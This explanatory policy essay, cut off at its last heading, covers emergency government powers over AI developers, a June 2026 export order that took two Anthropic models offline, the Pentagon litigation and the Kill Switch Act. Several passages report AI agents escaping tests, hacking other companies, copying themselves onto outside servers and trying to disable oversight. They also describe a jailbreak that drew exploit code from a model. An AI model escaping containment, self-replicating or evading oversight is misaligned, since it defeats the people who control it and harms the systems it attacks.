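# Emergency powers over AI developers: guarding against pretext without making the powers too slow to use

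## Emergency powers over AI developers and the ways they can fail

An emergency power over an AI developer is a legal power that lets a government restrict, halt or take over a company's work on artificial intelligence when officials judge that the work has become urgently dangerous. Regulators have long held comparable powers over aircraft and railways. The issue became practical for AI on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). In July, members of Congress introduced bills that would write an emergency power into statute. Much of the dispute is about how much officials should have to prove, to whom, and whether before or after the order takes effect. Such conditions make the power harder to misuse but can also make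 it slower to use.

### Developers, triggers and orders

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Lawmakers have tended to identify these developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026), gives the usual thresholds as 10²⁶ operations in an earlier federal rule and in a draft bill now before Congress, and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. But De Mooy treats it only as a screen, because companies can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, better algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute, and inexpensive adjustments after training can change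 what a model can do.

The trigger is the condition that allows a government to use an emergency power. It may be a capability, such as a model's ability, shown in a test, to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, or it may be an incident. In one incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. A capability trigger lets the government act before anyone is hurt, but officials must then rely on a forecast. Waiting for an incident gives them firmer evidence, though some damage has usually been done by then.

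An emergency order is a binding government order that suspends, restricts or takes control of a developer's activity because of urgent danger. A mild order might block one use of a model, such as help with hacking, or one class of users. A suspension stops or limits the training, release or use of a model, but leaves the developer under its owners' control. In a seizure, the state takes control of the developer, its models or its computers. A narrow order can become a broad one in practice. For example, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so an order about foreigners became a suspension for all users.

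Officials can mostly undo a suspension, because the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) stay on the same servers and the staff still work for the same company. When the order ends, the company can switch the model back on. Some losses remain, including revenue, a lead over rivals, and customers who no longer trust a supplier that a government can turn off overnight. A company with debts and a payroll may not survive a year-long suspension.

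Seizure is harder to undo than suspension. Once officials have copied the weights and learned the training methods, returning the company to its owners removes neither the copies nor the knowledge. Researchers may resign rather than work for the state, and compensating the owners does not bring them back. Seizure also makes the model available to whoever runs the government, while suspension keeps it out of use. Seizure therefore carries an additional risk of power concentration, in which a small group uses its command of advanced AI to gain control over others that no institution can check.

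### Abuse, mistake and the missed emergency

Perez uses the red stop button on an escalator to introduce the problem. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the button. The man died ten days later. The button can also fail in the opposite way, because anyone can press it without cause and a sudden stop can injure riders.

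Officials can fail to use emergency powers over AI when they are needed, or use them without cause. Orders issued without cause can be abusive or mistaken. An order is abusive if a government issues it on a pretext, which is a stated reason, such as safety, that hides the real one, such as punishing a critic. An order is mistaken if officials issue it in good faith on wrong facts, such as a false belief that a model could help build a weapon. A remedy for one may do little for the other. Better testing helps honest officials avoid mistakes, but it may not stop abusive orders, because dishonest officials may already know what the tests would show.

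Pretext can also be hard to recognize because the stated danger may be real. For example, two companies may sell models with the same flaw, and officials may act only against the one whose chief executive has criticized the government in interviews.

A missed emergency is a real danger against which the state acts too late or not at all. The cause may be legal or technical. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly a technical means of halting the system. Two language models coded the incidents, so the shares are best treated as rough. The split suggests that a new emergency statute would prevent only some missed emergencies, and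 perhaps the fewest among those involving the agents that worry people most.

A rule that prevents misuse of emergency powers can also make them too slow, as an invented case shows. Suppose the government may suspend a model only after a judge has read the evidence and agreed, which takes five days. In March a minister wants to punish a developer for criticizing the government, and cites a trick that gets the company's model to write malicious code. The judge learns that the same trick works on four rival models that the minister has left alone, and refuses. In September the same developer reports that its agents have escaped a test and are copying themselves onto outside servers. The minister applies that evening, in good faith. The judge agrees on the fifth day, but by then copies are running in a dozen countries and no order to the developer can stop them. Without the rule, the minister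 could have acted on the first evening in September, but could also have suspended the critic's model in March.

### Safeguards and when they cost time

A safeguard is a rule that limits an emergency power, and its drawbacks depend heavily on when it applies. Prior review is a check that an order must pass before it takes effect, so the public remains exposed to any danger in the meantime. Later review takes place while the order is in force, so the developer is bound until the review ends by an order that may turn out to be wrong. Both are checks on the government, whereas testing a model before its release is the government's check on the developer.

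Written findings are probably the least burdensome safeguard. Officials must state the danger, their evidence and why a milder order would not be enough. This commits them to one account that others can later check against the facts. Writing the findings delays the order by some hours if they must accompany it, and not at all if they may follow a few days later.

A burden of proof determines who must persuade whom, and how strong the evidence must be. It delays action at the start, when officials suspect a danger but haven't finished their tests, and a higher standard makes them wait longer.

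In a technical assessment, experts inside or outside government check the claim by testing the model. This is the safeguard most directly aimed at mistaken orders. If the law requires the evaluators' report before an order can be issued, the order must wait while they get access and run their tests. Evaluators who already know the model can work faster, which is one reason to support the enforceable access to evidence that Perez proposes for supervising authorities and independent evaluators.

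A legislative vote requires elected members outside the executive to consent to the order. It tests the order's political support more than its factual basis. Leaders have to convene members and brief them, perhaps on secret material, which delays the order if the vote must come first. A vote on whether to extend an order already in force does not delay the initial action.

Court review lets a judge examine both the legal basis and the evidence, and the government cannot dismiss that judge for ruling against it. If the judge must approve the order beforehand, the state has to wait for a hearing, though this can be quick when the judge hears only the government's side. A developer that sues afterwards remains subject to the order until the case is decided, unless the court pauses the order in the meantime.

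A time limit does not prevent a bad order from taking effect, but it limits the harm the order can do and forces officials to justify it again if they want to extend it. It can also interrupt the response to a real danger that outlasts the order if the renewal is not ready. De Mooy, writing about government review of models before release, wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its grounds.

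Lawmakers can combine a light initial burden with later review and a deadline by authorizing provisional orders. These are short emergency orders that officials issue on preliminary evidence and that lapse unless someone confirms them.

### US law in December 2026

As of December 2026, the United States appears to have no federal statute specifically for halting an AI model. Perez, in a text dated October 4, found that Congress had enacted none, and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but create no power to stop anything. Perez also surveyed forty governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

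Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm". Another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still awaiting a committee session in late August, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

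Until Congress acts, officials must rely on general powers. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* discusses what those powers might do, and three of the most promising it lists come up repeatedly. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends controlled goods, software or data abroad, or shows them to a foreign national inside the country. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies put certain contracts first, to promote the national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.

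None of these powers fits the job well. Export controls can be fast, since the Commerce Department can in some cases require a license for an action by sending a letter to a single company. But they concern foreign access and generally do not reach software that its maker has published for anyone to download, so they usually would not cover a model with openly released weights. The emergency economic powers also focus on foreign threats, whereas the danger that a model may slip out of its American developer's control originates in the United States.

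The Defense Production Act looks broader on paper. A memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could in theory order companies to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models, and calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act. No administration has used the Act's allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators. Critics have argued that a law about production cannot be used to restrict it. The memorandum describes that objection as legally dubious, though no court had tested it on AI at the time of writing. The Act also offers no easy route to seizure, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

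Much of the Act is also about to expire. A stopgap spending law extended it from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had still not agreed on the next stopgap as of November 30. That law would also have to extend the Act. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that some sections have no expiry date. The rest have lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025.

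### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

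The executive order does not authorize anyone to halt a model. Section 3(c) rules out reading the framework as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order could hardly have gone much further because, as De Mooy points out, an executive order can create new mandatory rules only by enforcing powers that a statute has already granted. Yet section 3(c) limits only the authority officials may draw from that section, and section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal authority untouched. The Commerce Department therefore had the same export powers after June 2 as before. Perez concludes that the order supplied no legal basis for the action against Anthropic, and the text supports that conclusion.

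It also gives developers little protection, because Section 5(c) creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a gap on the government's side, since a major developer can decline to take part, and leaves Congress to consider whether testing before release should be legally required.

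Voluntary arrangements can still delay a model's release. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, based on earlier voluntary agreements. De Mooy observes that nobody had defined when the waiting period began or what would happen when it ended. Such a request is not an emergency order, so a statute's safeguards for emergency orders would not apply to it unless Congress wrote them to cover requests too.

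## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Executive Order 14409 left agencies' older powers unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to take offline two of the most capable AI models then available. Officials acted within about a day of hearing about a danger. Whether that danger was their real reason is still disputed.

### From release to withdrawal

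On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this strong, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

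Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent of concerns about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, Fortune (2026) reported.

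Much of what is known about that Friday comes from unnamed sources on both sides. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. Eastern Time call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a license to provide either model to any foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

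### The talks and the return of the models

Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The law firm note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) points out that this letter gave no such relief for Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, since officials could vet a short list of infrastructure defenders but not the public.

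Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier pre-release access to its models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

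Commentators give different lengths for the shutdown. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored public access on July 1, so users of Fable 5 went 19 days without it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives 18 days but dates the return of public access to June 30, a day early.

The government never published a standard for imposing the order or for ending it. The nearest thing to a rule came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and it proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily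 others could find it. If a scale like that had been published by June, the two sides could have argued about how serious the jailbreak was using shared criteria, and not only about each other's good faith.

A negotiated settlement ended the order. While its best products were switched off, Anthropic offered access and cooperation that no statute required. Executive Order 14409 had described access before release as voluntary, and Anthropic says that part of what it promised continued earlier work. But a promise made under that pressure is only weakly voluntary. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

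### Is using a model an export?

Export controls apply to foreign nationals inside the United States through a "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home country. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use these letters to impose a license requirement immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation would need. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are private, but Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on June 16.

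Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The main objection is that a person who uses a model remotely receives no export. The user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the servers. The bureau had taken this view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the bureau's website after the order. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Members would have had little reason to do so if they thought the department already had that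 power.

The government could reply that giving foreign labs access to a model comes close to handing over the technology, because they can copy the model through distillation. A lab does this by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the form a computer runs. An engineer can do that with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is good, but its strength depends on distillation being about as hard as that reconstruction. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs distill models, which suggests it may be easier.

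A second objection is that the order was too broad. The regulation is about military intelligence in named countries, but the order applied to every foreign person, whether a Canadian lawyer or a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a license requirement this broad is unprecedented.

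Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested a theory that might avoid the first objection. Under it, some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop hacking tools that the law already controls. But Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter was about the models and never mentioned particular answers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", which carries some weight because he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its earlier fight with the Pentagon. However, he made that judgment on June 15, the day before the letter became public, and critics found more to object to in its text.

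The order was easiest to justify when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them handle the model weights, which more clearly count as technology. These employees were also among the people who might have repaired the safeguards.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order, and the first legal challenge came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion argued that no statute authorized the order. It also invoked the doctrine that Congress must clearly authorize executive decisions of major importance, which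 was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

The government lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued. No court appears to have ruled on the order while it was in force, or on Legion's case by early December. Lifting the order removed most of what Legion had asked the judge to stop, so the question of whether access is an export may stay open until the department sends another such letter.

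### The evidence about motive

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X the day after the order. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown officials the jailbreak, and that chief executive Dario Amodei refused when they asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model. Sacks described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic repaired the flaw. Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". According to the blogger Reece (2026), Sacks also denied that the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon was the reason for the order, though Reece suspected that the mistrust had played some part.

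Several facts support Sacks. The warning came from outside government, from a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. The controls also ended after Anthropic blocked the technique, as Sacks had said they should.

In a statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic called the affair "a misunderstanding" and did not accuse anyone of retaliation. It said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. In its later tests, every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response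 "seems way out of line" with it.

Anthropic and the officials were partly addressing different concerns. Anthropic assessed what the jailbreak had drawn out of Fable 5, which was apparently unremarkable. Officials seem to have feared what it might draw out next, since a much more capable model lay behind the same safeguards. An official could sincerely have held that fear on Friday night even if Anthropic was right about what the jailbreak had produced. The best evidence on whether the fear was justified would be an independent test of the safeguards. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had found too weak. But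 this account comes from Anthropic, which published it on the day the controls ended.

Sacks's charge that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is also hard to assess. The eventual repair involved training a new classifier, which Anthropic could hardly have done in 90 minutes. But it could have paused access while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the whole affair.

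The argument that the order was a pretext rests mostly on how officials had treated Anthropic before and on their not restricting other developers. In March the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Rasser recalls that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". After the June order, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, though Jassy had raised concerns about other labs' models too.

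An administration official told Axios that the others were spared because none of them surpassed the bar set by Mythos. But on June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. That developer received a request before release, whereas Anthropic received a binding order three days after release.

Amazon's report could have sincerely worried officials who were also happy to punish Anthropic. No court has decided why the government issued the June order, and no public document settles the question.

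### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Courts have examined the government's motives in the earlier dispute and reached different results. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, it began demanding that the company accept "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security.

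Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth followed with a post accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance" and barring military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4.

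Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes. It filed one in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

The San Francisco court ruled first, with Judge Rita Lin blocking the measures by preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after the filing. If Anthropic had sued over the June order the day it arrived and a court had ruled as quickly, the first ruling would have come on June 29, one day before the controls ended.

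Lin issued the full decision on August 27, 171 days after the filing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The evidence came largely from officials' own words and the order of events. Officials announced the punishment before doing the paperwork, and the memorandum meant to justify it described the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael was still emailing Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which Lin thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

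The government also failed to support its technical case when it had to defend it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up this misunderstanding if officials had raised their concerns with the company first.

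For that reason Lin also found a violation of due process. The Constitution generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right, but real urgency can justify providing them afterwards. Lin's example was a freeze on the assets of a suspected terrorist group, which might otherwise move the money. The Pentagon had shown no such urgency. The government would have a stronger case for acting first if outsiders might already be misusing a model, so we can't infer from this part of the ruling how a court would have treated the June order.

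Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to that kind of argument. On April 8 it had refused to suspend the label during the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the label over milder measures because it had to act quickly (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic had already pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying its models for up to six months.

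On September 25, 200 days after the filing, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Anthropic's models posed a national security risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the label was a pretext for retaliation. The majority held that Hegseth had acted within his powers under the statute and the Constitution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

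The two decisions are legally compatible, but they are in tension. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion under a different law. But both courts considered whether officials had a genuine security reason to distrust the same company in the same week, and only Lin found that they were retaliating. Anyone who cites the Pentagon dispute as evidence about the June order has to account for both rulings, and for the different department and stated reason behind that order.

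Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal Lin's decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and that request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

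## The case for a power that can be used at once

In June the Commerce Department acted within about a day, but only by stretching an export law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Its sponsors call the use of export law awkward and want Congress to create a dedicated power. Supporters of such a power tend to want few conditions on the first order, for reasons that come partly from AI safety and partly from an older debate about presidents and emergencies.

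### The argument from irreversible harm

A dangerous AI system could copy itself onto outside servers, or help someone carry out an attack, within hours or days of the first warning. Officials also know least at that point, because tests take time and the developer may not yet understand what its own system did. If they wait for proof, the harm may happen first. Suspending a model by mistake is also easier to correct than acting too late, because the company can switch the model back on, but nobody can recall copies that have spread or a released pathogen. Officials should therefore be able to suspend a model on preliminary evidence, and courts should not be able to block the first order while officials investigate.

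The case for a low threshold for suspending a model rests on comparing expected harms. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm that a suspension would prevent, and C the harm done by suspending a safe model. Suspending is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is a hundred times C, officials should act once p passes about 1%.

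American courts have used similar reasoning. Judge Learned Hand proposed that courts weigh "the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability" against the loss of free speech. In 1951 the Supreme Court adopted that test to uphold the convictions of Communist Party organizers, as the law professor Adrian Vermeule recounts in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*. The case also shows a danger of this test, which can justify almost any measure against an unlikely harm if the harm is large enough.

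### Who wants the power, and when they would use it

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill would let officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during security tests. Lieu cited such hacks on CNBC as the reason to pass the bill this year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In late November Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted the outgoing Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new one takes over (Broadband Breakfast,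 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

The bill's endorsers mostly defend having an off switch and say little about how much evidence officials should need before using it. Their statements, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office collected in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also imply different triggers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", which is a fairly low bar. Connor Leahy of ControlAI speaks of AIs that threaten national security, which could cover a great deal. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI refers to "a serious incident", which, like the bill itself, requires something to have already gone wrong.

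Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute comes closest to explaining why officials should not wait. Chaudhry argues that AI systems are close to running cyberattacks at machine speed and may soon give real help with chemical and biological weapons, and adds that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers.

Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. A respondent could easily support that requirement without wanting officials to order a shutdown on weak evidence.

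Analysts on internet forums want a first order that is quick to issue and hard to overturn. They like the FRONTIER Act's rule that no court may halt a provisional order.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the technical reason for acting quickly. Its authors are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. They explain that shutting down a system is fairly simple while it is confined to datacenters, but once copies are running on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, finding them all may be impossible. The last resorts they suggest for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. An unnecessary suspension seems minor by comparison. But the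 paper is about technical capacity and does not address how much proof an order should require or whether a judge should be able to lift it.

### How well the premises hold up

The difference between a contained system and one that has spread is a reason to act early, but an order to the developer may accomplish little once copies have escaped. L in the formula above therefore counts only the harm that a suspension would prevent. If the order would prevent a tenth of the damage, the threshold in the example rises from about 1% to about 9%.

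In the fastest emergencies, even a government that needs nobody's permission may act too late, because officials must first learn of the event and then reach the company. The developer's own monitoring and shutdown controls can work sooner. This is a reason to support the Kill Switch Act's requirement that developers be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The requirement also gives officials little new power to punish critics. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network defends the bill by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that companies able to stop their agents will win more customers. This is a good argument for requiring developers to have these controls, but it doesn't settle how readily the government should order their use.

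Misuse by outsiders, by contrast, usually builds up over time, because each day that a model with weak safeguards stays open to the public gives more people a chance to misuse it. Suspending the model on the fourth day is worse than suspending it on the first, but it still prevents later misuse. The exception is a model with openly released weights, because users keep their copies whatever the developer does. Lieu concedes that the Kill Switch Act does not cover such models. The argument from irreversible harm is strongest just before a developer publishes dangerous weights, but a bill that requires an incident first could not be used then.

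Early evidence will almost certainly be incomplete, but officials can often improve it quickly by asking the developer, who usually knows the system best. A call takes an hour or two, and officials would have reason to skip it only if they suspected the developer of concealing the danger.

A low threshold also makes abuse easier to hide. Hardly any test result could refute an official's claim that a danger has a 2% chance of being real, so someone acting on a pretext could nearly always meet the standard. Honest officials would also suspend many safe models. If they acted on a hundred separate warnings, each with a 1% chance of being right, about ninety-nine of the suspensions would be mistaken. Developers might then become slower to report their own accidents, and the government would lose the warnings it needs to act fast.

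Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not slow the building of models, and compared it to crash testing for cars. The comparison fits a shutdown that follows a known defect, but it fits an order based on preliminary evidence less well, because a crash test gathers evidence under known rules before anyone acts.

Suspension is also less reversible than supporters of the power assume. Users of Fable 5 waited 19 days, and one customer told a court that its business might not survive. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organizations that defend software against attack. If an intruder breaks into a hospital's computers through a flaw that the model would have found, lifting the order later does not undo the damage. Suspending a model can therefore cause irreversible harm, as can leaving it available, though supporters can fairly reply that the worst harms they have in mind are much larger.

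Even if all of this favors a low threshold, barring courts from reviewing the first order needs a further argument. The danger of later review is that a single judge, seeing the same incomplete evidence, could lift the order on the second day and the system could escape on the third. But requiring judges to defer to the government for a short period would prevent most such cases and still let judges stop a blatant abuse.

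### Posner and Vermeule on deference

*Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007), a defense of broad presidential powers written after the September 11 attacks, makes the fullest argument for deferring to the executive. It argues that, beyond some point, a society can gain security only by giving up some liberty, and can gain liberty only by giving up some security. An emergency raises the value of security, so the best balance shifts. The government must find the new balance quickly, and the executive has more information than judges or legislators and can act faster and in secret. Judges and legislators will therefore tend to make policy worse when they try to correct it, even though the executive also makes mistakes. Posner and Vermeule conclude that judges should uphold an emergency measure if it has any rational basis, and they observe that judges have mostly done so.

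The claim about speed applies to AI fairly well, but the claim about knowledge does not. Secret government intelligence may be most of the evidence in a terrorism case, but in an AI emergency most of the evidence is usually in the developer's logs and test results. The June warning came from another company, and Judge Lin found that Pentagon officials had misunderstood how much control Anthropic kept over a deployed model. Officials may well know more than a judge does, but because the developer usually has most of the evidence, they have reason to consult it before acting and little reason to rely on their own first impression.

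Courts can also defer to officials and still review what they do. Davies, in a review of *Terror in the Balance*, accepts for the sake of argument that officials fighting terrorism are as well-intentioned as any others, but still wants judges to check that their actions are reasonable. Since courts already tend to defer on national security, excluding them would gain the government little speed in a real emergency. Excluding them would matter most in the unusual case where the evidence of bad faith is plain enough to overcome a judge's normal caution. Tsai, in *Manufactured Emergencies*, proposes that courts stop deferring whenever there is reason to believe that officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. A court could apply that rule within days, but only if the law lets it hear the case.

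### Vermeule on precautions against abuse

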